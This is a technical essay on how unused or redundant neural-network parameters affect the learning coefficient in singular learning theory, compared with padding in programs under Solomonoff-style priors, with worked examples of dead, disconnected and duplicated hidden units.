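# Unused units, redundant parameters and program length: when degeneracy works like padding

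## How unused parameters and unused program text are counted

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, is a branch of Bayesian statistics about models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. A network's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. If a unit inside the network has no influence on the output, the parameters that feed into it can take any value. In the theory, a trained network's complexity depends on the share of all possible parameter settings that perform almost as well. Parameters that do nothing don't change that share, so they add no complexity.

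Algorithmic information theory, an older subject, measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Unused text doesn't add to this complexity either. A programmer can extend a short program to any fixed length with padding, which can be any text because the machine never executes it.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, compare the two measures as "two notions of simplicity" and prove a bound that connects them. The comparison needs care because a bit of program text either has to have a certain value or doesn't, whereas a parameter can matter a great deal, slightly, or only on rare inputs.

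### A small network and its excess loss

The example here is a network with one hidden layer, which passes N input numbers to H hidden units and combines their results into M outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by an incoming weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each output receives this result multiplied by its own outgoing weight. If each output also has a bias, the network has H(N + M + 1) + M parameters, so ten inputs, twenty hidden units and one output give 241. The letter w stands for the whole list of parameters, which is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

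The loss of a network with parameter setting w is the average negative log probability it gives to the right answer over the data distribution. The excess loss K(w) is that loss minus the loss of the best setting. It is never negative, and is zero at a perfect solution. If the network predicts numbers with Gaussian noise of unit variance and can represent the truth exactly, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between its output and the correct output.

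The average is taken over everything the data source could produce, not over the training sample. A parameter that matters only on inputs the source never produces therefore has no effect on K.

### The volume of good solutions

The parameter settings in which every parameter lies between −1 and 1 form a cube, and V(ε) is the fraction of that cube where the excess loss is at most ε. The useful measure of complexity is how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

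With one parameter and K(w) = w², K ≤ ε means that w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε in a range of length 2, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2).

With d parameters and K(w) = w₁² + … + w_d², the good region is a ball of radius √ε. To find its volume, substitute wᵢ = √ε·uᵢ in every coordinate. Each dwᵢ in the integral becomes √ε·duᵢ, and the condition becomes u₁² + … + u_d² ≤ 1, which no longer contains ε. The factor √ε comes out d times:

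volume = ε^(d/2) × (volume of the unit ball in d dimensions).

Unequal curvatures change the volume only by a constant factor, so the exponent is still d/2. If K is c₁w₁² + … + c_d·w_d² with positive coefficients, the ball becomes an ellipsoid and the factor is 1/√(c₁⋯c_d).

Now suppose that K depends on only k of the d parameters, again through a sum of squares, and that the other d − k are free. The integral splits into two factors. The k used parameters give a constant times ε^(k/2), as before. The free parameters give 2^(d−k), the volume of their full range, which cancels when we divide by the volume of the cube. The result is proportional to ε^(k/2), so each free parameter lowers the exponent by 1/2.

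Daniel Murfet gives an example in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP. If there are ten variables and the loss is a sum of eight squares, the best solutions form a two-dimensional plane, and the exponent is 8/2 rather than the 10/2 it would be with ten squares.

Loss functions of real networks are seldom sums of squares, but a version of the same law survives. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the general result, which is that for small ε

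V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number that never exceeds d/2 when the prior is positive at the best solutions. The whole number m is the multiplicity. The logarithm multiplies the power law m − 1 times, so no logarithm appears when m = 1. For d independent quadratic parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means that V(ε) shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, so good settings are more plentiful at any small tolerance.

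A network can have several different good solutions, and a single exponent for the whole space reflects only the most plentiful kind. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies the same definition inside a small ball around one solution, and the resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient. Researchers estimate it for trained networks by sampling nearby parameters, because these networks have too many parameters for direct integration.

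The general law assumes that K is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. ReLU has a kink at zero and can break this assumption. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post on the theory, says the law probably extends to such cases under suitable conditions. For simple ReLU networks, one can also compute the volume directly, as above.

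### Why Bayesian learning favours a small λ

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameters chosen before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior probability of each w by the probability that the network with parameters w assigns to the n observed data points. Rescaling these products so that they total 1 gives the posterior. Their total before rescaling is the evidence, and the free energy F is minus the logarithm of the evidence. A low free energy means the model, prior included, predicted the data well.

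Watanabe's formula for the free energy is

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the best solution on the n data points and the logarithm is natural. The full statement has a further term, −(m−1) log log n, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

A rough argument shows where λ log n comes from. A setting with excess loss K(w) gives the data about e^(−nK(w)) times the probability that the best solution gives it. Settings therefore contribute nearly in full to the evidence when K(w) is below 1/n, and almost nothing when it is well above 1/n. This makes the evidence about e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n). That volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so minus the logarithm of the evidence is about nL + λ log n. In the one-parameter case, the integral of e^(−nw²) is √(π/n), so the λ log n term is ½ log n. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that in ordinary models without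 degeneracy, "every parameter costs half a log n".

The argument ignores random variation in the data. Watanabe's proof accounts for it under a condition on how much the log-probabilities vary. This condition holds whenever the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

When two solutions fit equally well but have different local learning coefficients, the posterior odds favouring the neighbourhood of the one with the smaller coefficient grow like n raised to the difference in λ. With a million data points, one used parameter fewer (a difference of one half) multiplies the odds by about 1,000, and two fewer multiply them by a million. Even a flat prior over the cube produces this preference, because the neighbourhood of the more degenerate solution contains more settings that work. *Patterning* (2026) calls this effect internal model selection, following Watanabe.

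With enough data, a solution with even slightly lower loss still wins, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only like log n. At a million data points, using one fewer parameter reduces the complexity term by ½ log n ≈ 6.9, which is equivalent to about 0.000007 of loss per data point. A solution that uses one fewer parameter but has higher loss can therefore win only if the difference in loss per data point is smaller than that.

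If the model can represent the truth, the same coefficient λ also determines the expected excess loss on new data, which is about λ/n for the Bayesian prediction that averages over the posterior.

These theorems are about Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Levine says a central open question is whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

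### Programs, machines and shortest descriptions

For programs, the corresponding objects are strings of bits. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer. Given a description of a machine T followed by some input, it produces what T would have produced on that input. Ordinary programming languages are universal in this sense, apart from limits on memory.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written C(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a chosen universal machine. Changing the machine changes C(f) by at most a constant, because a program for one machine can run on another with a simulator of the first machine in front of it, and the simulator's length doesn't depend on f. That constant can be large compared with a short program, so small differences in C mean little.

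Take all programs of exactly ℓ bits. There are 2^ℓ of them. If k particular bits must have particular values and the other ℓ − k can be anything, then 2^(ℓ−k) programs qualify, a fraction

2^(ℓ−k) / 2^ℓ = 2^(−k).

The fraction does not depend on the total length ℓ. With 30 fixed bits, it is about one in a billion, whether the programs are 100 bits long or 100,000. An example is a program that finishes its work after reading 30 bits and treats the rest as padding.

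### From parameters to bits

Parameters obey almost the same arithmetic. To fix one parameter to within √ε of its correct value, in a range from −1 to 1, is to keep a fraction √ε of the possibilities. Fixing k of them keeps ε^(k/2), and the free parameters drop out just as the padding did. (The ball of the earlier calculation is somewhat smaller than this box, but only by a factor that does not depend on ε.) Written as a power of two,

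ε^(k/2) = 2^(−(k/2)·log₂(1/ε)).

So if we count fixed program bits, each used parameter adds ½ log₂(1/ε) bits and each free parameter adds none. Lau and colleagues use the same conversion in general form. The number of bits needed to specify the good region around a solution is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of volume that region fills, which is about λ log₂(1/ε) for small ε.

The answer depends on ε, and something has to determine it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, settle the matter by considering a message in two parts. A sender first transmits the network's parameters, rounded to a grid, and then transmits the data in a code based on the rounded network's predictions. A coarse grid makes the first part short, but the predictions are worse and the second part grows by about nε. A fine grid does the reverse. With k used parameters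 the total extra length, in natural-log units, is roughly

nε + (k/2) log(1/ε),

and setting the derivative to zero gives ε = k/(2n). The best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which corresponds to a grid spacing of order 1/√n for each parameter. Any finer precision would be wasted, because n data points cannot tell such close neighbours apart. For singular models in general, Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code has an excess length of λ log n, with the same log log n correction as in the free energy.

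With ε = 1/n and n = 1,000,000, a used parameter counts as ½ log₂(1,000,000), or about 10 bits. Three used parameters then narrow the possibilities to one in a billion, about as much as 30 fixed bits of program text.

The number of program bits equivalent to one used parameter depends on the amount of data. A used parameter counts for about 5 bits at a thousand data points and about 15 at a billion, while a fixed program bit always counts for one. Each halving of the tolerance ε adds λ bits to the number needed to specify a solution, hence half a bit per used parameter, and nothing in the program count corresponds to this. Comparing a learning coefficient with a program length therefore requires stating either the number of data points n or the tolerance ε.

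A second mismatch is that the volume depends on the data distribution, since K is an average over it, whereas C(f) depends on what f does with every possible input. *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post from the company Goodfire, derives parallel bounds on prediction error for Bayesian learning over programs and over networks. In the bound for programs, the term for a good predictor is the length of its shortest program. In the bound for networks, the corresponding term is minus the logarithm of a volume fraction. But this volume contains only the settings that closely match the predictor on all inputs, so a setting that matches on average over the training distribution may be excluded.

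Troiani and Murfet connect the two counts more directly. They consider the probability that a universal machine, fed with random bits, produces a given data set. The negative logarithm of that probability acts as a code length for the data. They show that it is at most nL + λ log n, minus the log log n term, plus a constant for describing the model. The proof constructs one fixed program that draws parameters from the prior with increasing precision and generates data from them. So λ log n appears in a theory of programs, but as an upper bound. The theorem leaves open whether some other program describes the same data in far fewer bits.

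### When counting parameters gives the wrong λ

The one-half rule assumes that a solution is minimally singular, meaning that, after a suitable change of coordinates, K is locally a sum of squares in some of the coordinates and does not depend on the rest. The number of squares is then the number of used parameters, which equals 2λ. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the simple case, in which λ is half the number of directions perpendicular to the set of perfect solutions.

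For this reason 2λ is a natural effective parameter count, although outside the minimally singular case it need not be the number of anything. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also uses the term "effective parameter count" for a measure of how many parameters matter to a network's computation.

The smallest exception with two interacting parameters is K(a, b) = a²b². Up to a constant factor, this is the excess loss of a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the correct output is always zero. The perfect solutions form the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

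The area is easy to compute. The condition K ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter of the square where a and b are both positive, every b qualifies as long as a ≤ √ε, and for larger a the limit is b ≤ √ε/a. The area of that quarter is

√ε + ∫ (√ε/a) da, with a from √ε to 1, which equals √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The other three quarters of the square are the same, so this is also the fraction for the whole square. The power of ε is 1/2, with one logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Two independent quadratic parameters, K = a² + b², would give λ = 1.

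| Excess loss | λ | m | Fraction of the square at ε = 0.000001 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 20.3 |
| a² (b is free) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0079 | 7.0 |

Both parameters affect the loss somewhere in the square, but together they take three fewer bits than a single used parameter. The difference comes from the logarithm.

Watanabe gives two rules that cover all three rows. If K is a sum of terms that involve separate parameters, its coefficient is the sum of the terms' coefficients. If K is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. Since a² and b² each have coefficient 1/2, a² + b² has coefficient 1 and a²b² has coefficient 1/2.

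For K = a²b², the used parameters are easier to count away from the crossing point at the origin. Near a = 0, b = 1, one can take the product ab as a new coordinate, and K is its square. That solution is minimally singular, with one used parameter and one free. At the origin, λ is easy to get wrong in either direction. K depends on both parameters, which suggests λ = 1. The usual test for flat directions uses the matrix of second derivatives, and these are all zero at the origin, which suggests λ = 0.

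A parameter can also take fewer bits without having a partner. If K(w) = w⁴, the condition K ≤ ε allows |w| up to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The parameter is used, since every change to it raises the loss, but at a million data points it takes 5 bits, while a quadratic parameter takes 10. Half the number of parameters that are not free is therefore only an upper limit on λ, which can be much lower.

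## A short program padded with code that never runs

The first case is a program stored in a file of fixed size that is larger than the program needs. Everything in this case can be worked out exactly, so it is the reference point for the neural networks.

Suppose every file must be exactly 10,000 bits long. One program needs 1,000 bits to do its work. Another, which makes different predictions, needs 2,000. The shorter program leaves 9,000 bits that the machine never executes, and each of them can be 0 or 1, so 2^9000 different files run it. Only 2^8000 files run the longer one. A uniform prior, which gives all 2^10000 files the same probability, therefore gives the shorter program a total of

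2^9000 / 2^10000 = 2^(−1000)

and the longer one 2^(−2000). The shorter program is more probable by a factor of 2^1000, although the prior contains no penalty on length.

Lucius Bushnaq, who also wrote *From SLT to AIT*, posed this argument as a question in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*. His padding was an arbitrary string assigned to a variable, DEADCODE, that the program never uses. He came to the question from singular learning theory and wanted to know whether a uniform prior favours simple programs in the same way it favours degenerate networks.

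The file also has to mark where the live code ends. If the marker takes g bits, the two counts become 2^(9000−g) and 2^(8000−g), and their ratio is still 2^1000. The file format fixes g, so it is the same for both programs. In a 10,000-bit file, for instance, a 14-bit field at the front is enough to record where any program stops.

Some ways of marking the padding slightly restrict what it can contain. Bushnaq's dead code sits between quotation marks, so it can't contain a quotation mark. If each character takes 8 bits, this rules out one character in 256 at every position. This removes about 6.4 bits of freedom in 9,000 bits of padding, and about 5.6 in 8,000. This loss is small compared with a difference of 1,000 bits, but it grows with the amount of padding, so it isn't a constant. Padding that comes after a stop mark has no such restriction.

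### Programs of any length

The better-known prior over programs allows programs of any length. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a universal starting point for prediction. Each program p has weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. This is the chance of getting those bits from |p| tosses of a fair coin. The prior probability of an output is the total weight of the programs that produce it.

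If every padded version counts as a separate program, these weights add up to infinity. A 1,000-bit program has 2^j versions with j bits of padding, each with weight 2^(−1000−j), so together they contribute 2^(−1000) for each of the infinitely many values of j. *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) gives a similar argument and describes Leonid Levin's remedy of using a prefix-free language, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. One example is a document format in which every file ends with a closing command that can appear nowhere else. The weights of all programs in a prefix-free language total at most 1.

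A programmer can still put padding inside a prefix-free program, before the closing command, but it barely alters the program's weight. Consider the versions of the 1,000-bit program that are 2,000 bits long. There are 2^(1000−g) of them, each with weight 2^(−2000), so they add 2^(−1000−g). The total goes from 2^(−1000) to

2^(−1000) · (1 + 2^(−g)),

which for a ten-bit marker is an increase of 0.1%. Other amounts of padding add to this, but not by much. The machine must be able to tell from the marker how much to skip, so the markers for different amounts must themselves be prefix-free, and the sum of 2^(−g) over all of them is at most 1. One block of padding, of any length, can therefore at most double the program's weight, which is equivalent to making the program one bit shorter.

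The explicit weight in Solomonoff's prior and the number of padded copies in the fixed-length prior favor short programs for the same reason. If 10,000 coin tosses fill a file, the chance that the first 1,000 spell out a particular program is 2^(−1000), whatever the other 9,000 are. The weight 2^(−|p|) therefore already includes every way of continuing the file. Including the padded continuations separately would count them twice, so Troiani and Murfet sum only over minimal programs, those that the machine has read exactly to the end when it writes the last bit of the output.

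### The objection that padding cancels out

A commenter objected to Bushnaq that any dead code that fits into the shorter program also fits into the longer one, so the net effect is "a wash" and the ratio between the two stays at 2^1000. This is correct for Solomonoff's prior, because the factor 1 + 2^(−g) applies to both programs and nothing limits their total length.

The objection fails once program length is limited. In a 10,000-bit file, the shorter program has room for 9,000 bits of padding, but the longer one would need 11,000 bits to carry the same amount. Bushnaq had proposed a prior that is uniform over all programs up to 10^90 bytes and falls exponentially beyond that. When asked why the longer program wouldn't have 2^1000 times fewer padded versions below the cap, the commenter agreed that it would, but replied that Solomonoff's prior has no cap, so they were talking about different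 priors. The capped prior is the better model for neural networks, since an engineer fixes the number of parameters before training and every parameter a solution uses leaves one fewer free.

Allowing files shorter than the maximum length makes little difference. If files can have at most 10,000 bits, the two programs have 2^9001 − 1 and 2^8001 − 1 versions, and the ratio is again about 2^1000. Roughly half of all the versions have the maximum length.

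Another comment in the same discussion shows that even without a cap, a prior must penalise length at least exponentially on average. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average probability is at most 2^(−ℓ). This result does not depend on padding, because it also holds for shortest programs. Every output string S has a shortest program that prints it. These programs are all different, and each is at most c bits longer than its S, where c is the overhead of a print instruction. At least 2^ℓ of them are therefore no longer than ℓ + c bits.

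A prior can put half its probability on a single program a million bits long, but on average it must give long programs less probability than short ones.

### A bound on total prediction error

*From SLT to AIT* uses the count of padded programs to derive a guarantee about prediction, Claim 1. The data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with a label yᵢ that is 0 or 1. A program μ, unknown to the learner, generated the labels at random, with a probability of label 1 that depends on the input. The learner gives every program of exactly ℓ bits the prior probability 2^(−ℓ). For each input, it runs all of these programs, reads each output as the binary digits of a probability, and predicts with their weighted average. When the true label arrives, it updates the programs' weights by Bayes' rule.

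The programs run on a plain, monotone universal machine. "Plain" means that programs need not be prefix-free, so any bits may follow a working program. "Monotone" means that the machine reads its program and writes its output in one direction only, without erasing. A program on such a machine doesn't need an end marker. As Leon Lang explains in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, if a program's output goes on forever, the machine never reaches the bits that follow the program. One example is a program that writes out the endless digits of a probability.

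Claim 1 says that if the shortest program for μ fits into ℓ bits, the learner's expected total loss, in bits, satisfies

total loss ≤ C(μ) + H₁ + … + Hₙ.

C(μ) is the length of that shortest program. Hᵢ is the entropy of the i-th label, which is the average loss on that label for someone who already knows μ.

For the proof, write p(yᵢ|xᵢ) for the probability that program p gives to the i-th label. Without rescaling, the weights after i labels would total

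Zᵢ = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ) · p(y₁|x₁) ⋯ p(yᵢ|xᵢ), with Z₀ = 1.

The learner's probability for the i-th label is Zᵢ/Zᵢ₋₁. In the product of all n of these predictions every intermediate Z cancels, which leaves Zₙ. The learner's total loss is therefore −log₂ Zₙ. (Zₙ is the evidence that appeared earlier in the free energy, with a sum over programs in place of an integral over parameters.)

Every term in the sum is non-negative, so leaving terms out can only make it smaller. Keep only the padded copies of the shortest program for μ. There are 2^(ℓ−C(μ)) of them, each with prior probability 2^(−ℓ), and they all make the same predictions as μ. Hence

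Zₙ ≥ 2^(−C(μ)) · μ(y₁|x₁) ⋯ μ(yₙ|xₙ).

Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that, for every sequence of labels, the learner's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most C(μ) bits. Averaging over the labels that μ generates turns the loss of μ into the sum of entropies, which completes the proof.

The guarantee, like the fraction of padded copies, does not depend on the file length ℓ. If μ has 1,000 bits and its labels involve no randomness, the entropies are zero and the learner loses at most 1,000 bits in total, however long it continues. Each time it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. For Bayesian learning over network parameters, the corresponding excess instead grows like λ log n. Claim 1 also requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, whereas the main theorems of singular learning theory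 assume independent draws from one distribution.

Most of this proof doesn't depend on programs. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the general result that when a learner averages over a countable set of predictors, its loss exceeds that of any one predictor by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's prior weight. This holds for any prior with positive weights. Program length matters only for working out the weight of μ, which for a uniform prior we do by counting padded copies. Bushnaq expects that basically nothing in this part of his post is new.

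The count gives a lower limit on the weight of μ, since different programs may compute the same thing. Nate Soares argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that having many codes is another way for a function to be simple. For finite output strings on a prefix-free machine, by the coding theorem, the total weight of all the codes is at most a constant factor larger than the weight of the shortest one. Lang thinks this probably fails for functions. The standard proof relies on recognising programs when they produce the target, and no algorithm can check in general that a program agrees with a function on infinitely many inputs. So the fraction of files that compute a function f is at least 2^(−C(f)), up to a factor that depends on the marker's length, but it might be much larger.

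Nobody could run the learner of Claim 1, because no general method can tell which programs will keep producing digits and which are stuck. *From SLT to AIT* therefore repeats the argument for a machine with limited memory and steps, and later for network parameters. On the limited machine, the true μ may be too slow to run. The learner's total loss is then at most the length of any program that runs within the limits, plus that program's expected loss on the data.

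### Four properties of padding

Unused parameters in a network work like padding to the extent that they share these properties:

1. Padding is wholly free. Its bits can take any values in any combination, and the output stays the same on every input, including inputs that never occur in the data.

2. Marking it off costs a constant number of bits, which depends neither on how much padding there is nor on how long the live program is.

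3. Every live bit costs the same. Each one halves the number of files that work, however much or little it matters to the output. If the last 500 bits of a 2,000-bit program handle an input that turns up once in a billion cases, and no shorter program computes the same function, they still count as 500 bits.

4. Changing the programming language changes lengths by at most a constant, the length of a simulator. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) states the matching result for priors, which change by at most a constant factor. If a simulator takes 300 bits in either direction, the shortest programs of 1,000 and 2,000 bits become at most 1,300 and at least 1,700 bits long in the new language, and the simpler one keeps an advantage of at least 2^400. On machines with limited resources the new machine also needs somewhat more time and memory. By Bushnaq's estimate, a program that took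 t steps may need on the order of t log t.

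## One hidden unit the network does not need

The nearest thing to padding in a neural network is a hidden unit the network does not need. A unit can be redundant in several ways, which add different amounts to the learning coefficient λ. Like padding, a dead unit adds nothing, but some redundant units add almost as much as a useful one.

Suppose a network with one hidden layer computes the correct function and needs all of its units, and we add one more unit with N incoming weights b = (b₁, …, b_N) and M outgoing weights a = (a₁, …, a_M). If σ is the nonlinear function, the new unit adds a_k·σ(b·x) to output k, where b·x stands for b₁x₁ + … + b_N x_N. If small adjustments to the other units cannot cancel this contribution, K is, up to constant factors, the excess loss of the old network plus a separate term for the new unit. The coefficients of separate terms add, so each kind of redundancy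 contributes a definite amount to λ.

The smooth examples below use tanh, an S-shaped function that is zero at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The tanh units in these calculations have no bias; a bias would act as one more incoming weight, on an input that is always 1. A tanh unit that the network needs normally uses all N + M of its weights, so it contributes (N + M)/2 to λ. With ten inputs and five outputs, this is 7.5, or about 150 bits at a million data points.

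### A dead unit

A ReLU unit with bias c outputs zero whenever b·x + c is zero or negative. If every input number lies between −1 and 1, then b·x is never larger than |b₁| + … + |b_N|, so the unit is dead whenever

c ≤ −(|b₁| + … + |b_N|).

Within the region where this inequality holds, the incoming weights and the bias can vary without changing the output. The outgoing weights can take any value, because they multiply zero. With ten inputs and five outputs, all 16 parameters are free and the unit adds 0 to λ. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, prove a similar statement for training inputs of length at most 1.

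Keeping the unit dead takes some bits, because its parameters have to lie in that region. If all parameters range from −1 to 1 and there is one input, the region c ≤ −|b₁| is a triangle that fills a quarter of the square of possible values. For N inputs the fraction is 1/(2·(N+1)!), which for ten inputs is about one in 80 million, or 26 bits. This number depends heavily on the prior. If the bias can instead range from −10 to 10, the fraction for ten inputs is one quarter, or 2 bits. Under either prior, the number of bits does not depend on the number of data points, so it works like the marker that separates padding from live code.

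Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, turns this into a rule for computing λ. If a ReLU unit is zero on all inputs, and stays zero under small changes of the parameters, one can delete the unit and all its weights. Her example is a unit that computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) with nonnegative inputs. The sum is at most −1, so the unit always outputs zero.

The same unit would output 1 on the input (−1, −1). It is dead only relative to a distribution that contains no such inputs, whereas padding can be changed without affecting the output on any input. If someone later runs the network on negative inputs, the dead unit's weights begin to affect the output, and training has not constrained them. A smaller version of the problem arises within a single distribution. Fukumizu and colleagues define an inactive ReLU unit by its output on the training inputs,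 and point out that it may still fire on other inputs.

A dead unit is harder to arrange when the inputs are unbounded. If the inputs are Gaussian, every ReLU unit with a nonzero incoming weight fires on some of them. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove an upper bound on the free energy. When the inputs are bounded, a surplus unit in the first hidden layer adds nothing to the bound's coefficient of log n. In the general case it adds half the number of its outgoing weights, though the actual increase can be smaller if the unit fires extremely rarely.

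The proof works directly with the volume of a region in which the necessary parameters lie within about 1/√n of their correct values, while the surplus ones can lie anywhere in fixed intervals that keep the surplus units off. Only the necessary parameters make this region shrink as n grows. Units in later layers are easier to keep off because their inputs come from ReLU units and are never negative. Negative incoming weights and a negative bias are therefore enough for any data.

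### A disconnected unit

Setting all the outgoing weights to zero also removes a unit's influence, for any σ. The N incoming weights are then free. But the M outgoing weights are not, because the unit is still active and any nonzero outgoing weight would pass its activity on. With Gaussian noise of unit variance, the unit's term in K is

½ (a₁² + … + a_M²) · (average of σ(b·x)² over the data).

This is a sum of M squares, so a disconnected unit adds M/2 to λ.

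With five outputs, the penalty is 5/2 times the log of the number of data points, which is about 25 bits at a thousand data points, 50 at a million and 75 at a billion. The dead unit takes 26 bits regardless of the amount of data.

So a unit can be switched off and still require precisely set weights. A dead unit only has to satisfy an inequality, and the region this defines keeps its volume however small the tolerance ε becomes. A disconnected unit has to satisfy M equations, a₁ = 0, …, a_M = 0. A network can satisfy these only approximately, and the required precision, about 1/√n per weight, rises with the amount of data. A programmer can disable a whole block of code with a single bit, which is exactly 0 or 1 and so doesn't need this increasing precision.

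One can also set the incoming weights to zero. A tanh unit without a bias then outputs tanh(0) = 0, so its outgoing weights can take any value, but the N incoming weights must stay at zero. This adds N/2, which is 5 for ten inputs, whether there are five outputs or one. With one output, a useful unit adds 5.5, only slightly more.

An experiment by Fukumizu and colleagues illustrates how this kind of unit differs from a dead one. They trained small tanh and ReLU networks to fit ten noisy data points exactly, which took five hidden units in either case. They then added surplus units, with zero incoming weights in the tanh networks and dead in the ReLU networks, and applied a little random noise to all the parameters. Over 1,000 trials, the error on new data rose with the number of surplus tanh units, but not with the number of surplus ReLU units. Noise in the incoming weights activated the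 tanh units but not the dead ReLU units.

### Incoming and outgoing weights both at zero

Suppose now that both sets of weights of a tanh unit are zero. Training that penalises large weights tends to push redundant units towards this point. Near zero, tanh(z) is approximately z, so the unit adds about a_k·(b·x) to output k. Its term in K is half of |a|² times the average of (b·x)², where |a|² stands for a₁² + … + a_M². If no input is a linear combination of the others, that average lies between two positive multiples of |b|². Hence K behaves like

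|a|² · |b|².

The coefficient is M/2 for |a|² alone and N/2 for |b|² alone. By Watanabe's rule for products, the unit adds the smaller of the two, min(M, N)/2. The general upper bound derived by Kurumadani (2026) in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives the same value for one redundant unit.

The minimum arises because two families of perfect solutions meet at this point, one with a = 0 and b arbitrary, the other with b = 0 and a arbitrary. One family needs M weights at zero and the other needs N. The family that needs fewer zeros has more near-perfect settings around it, so it determines λ. When M = N, both families have equally many near-perfect settings around them, and the volume gains a logarithmic factor, as it does for K = a²b².

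| Extra unit (N = 10, M = 5) | Condition | Added to λ | Bits at a million data points | Bits at a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU unit | one inequality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnected unit | 5 outgoing weights at zero | 5/2 | 50 | 75 |
| Tanh unit, all weights zero | 5 outgoing or 10 incoming weights at zero | 5/2 | 50 | 75 |
| Tanh unit, only incoming weights zero | 10 incoming weights at zero | 5 | 100 | 149 |
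| Useful tanh unit | 15 weights at correct values | 15/2 | 150 | 224 |

The bits in the table are λ log₂ n and leave out fixed costs such as the dead unit's 26.

Setting the incoming weights of a disconnected unit to zero does not reduce the penalty when the network has five outputs and ten inputs, but it would halve it, from 5 to 5/2, with ten outputs and five inputs.

The result also depends on the slope of σ at zero. If σ(z) = z², the output is quadratic in the incoming weights, K behaves like |a|²|b|⁴, and the unit adds the smaller of M/2 and N/4. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, shows that with one input, one output and σ(z) = z^r, the coefficient is 1/(2r) when the correct output is zero.

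A ReLU unit with a bias behaves differently at the point where all its parameters are zero. If the inputs are bounded, the parameter settings that satisfy the dead-unit inequality form a cone with its tip at that point. The cone fills the same fraction of every small cube around the tip, so the unit is dead at a fixed share of the nearby settings, and it adds 0.

### A duplicated unit

A unit can also be redundant while it is fully active. Take a network with one output, and a tanh unit in it with incoming weights β and a nonzero outgoing weight α. Replace it by two units with incoming weights b and b′ and outgoing weights a and a′. Together they contribute

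a·tanh(b·x) + a′·tanh(b′·x),

which equals the original contribution if b = b′ = β and a + a′ = α. Suppose that a and a′ are both nonzero.

To find λ, describe the two units by four new quantities:

- the total outgoing weight s = a + a′,
- the weighted average u = (a·b + a′·b′)/s of the incoming weights,
- the difference δ = b′ − b between the incoming weights,
- the outgoing weight a of one of the units.

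That makes 1 + N + N + 1 = 2N + 2 numbers, as many as before. Expanding both tanh functions around u·x gives

s·tanh(u·x) + (a·a′/2s)·tanh″(u·x)·(δ·x)² + terms of third and higher order in δ.

The first-order terms in δ have cancelled, because u is the weighted average.

The first term has the form of a single tanh unit, so s and u are N + 1 used parameters, exactly as many as the original unit had. When δ = 0, the split of s between a and a′ makes no difference to the output. When δ is small but not zero, a only changes a constant factor in the second term. It is therefore free. The N differences in δ change the output at second order, and since K is an average squared error, they enter K at fourth order:

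K behaves like (s − α)² + |u − β|² + |δ|⁴.

Each of the N differences therefore counts 1/4, like the single parameter in K = w⁴, and the duplicate adds N/4 to λ. (This assumes that no adjustment of s, u or the other units can cancel the second-order term. The assumption can fail for unusual inputs, for instance if only a few distinct values occur.)

With one input, the duplicate adds 1/4, or 5 bits at a million data points, which is less than the 1/2, or 10 bits, that a disconnected unit with one output adds. With two inputs, both add 1/2. With ten inputs, the duplicate adds 10/4 = 5/2, or 50 bits, while the disconnected unit still adds 1/2.

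Kurumadani's bound also gives 1/4 for one input, at the point where δ and the duplicate's outgoing weight a′ are both zero. The factor a·a′ in the second term vanishes there, and the duplicate's part of K behaves like a′²|δ|⁴. For N inputs, the duplicate adds the smaller of 1/2 and N/4, which is 1/2 for ten inputs.

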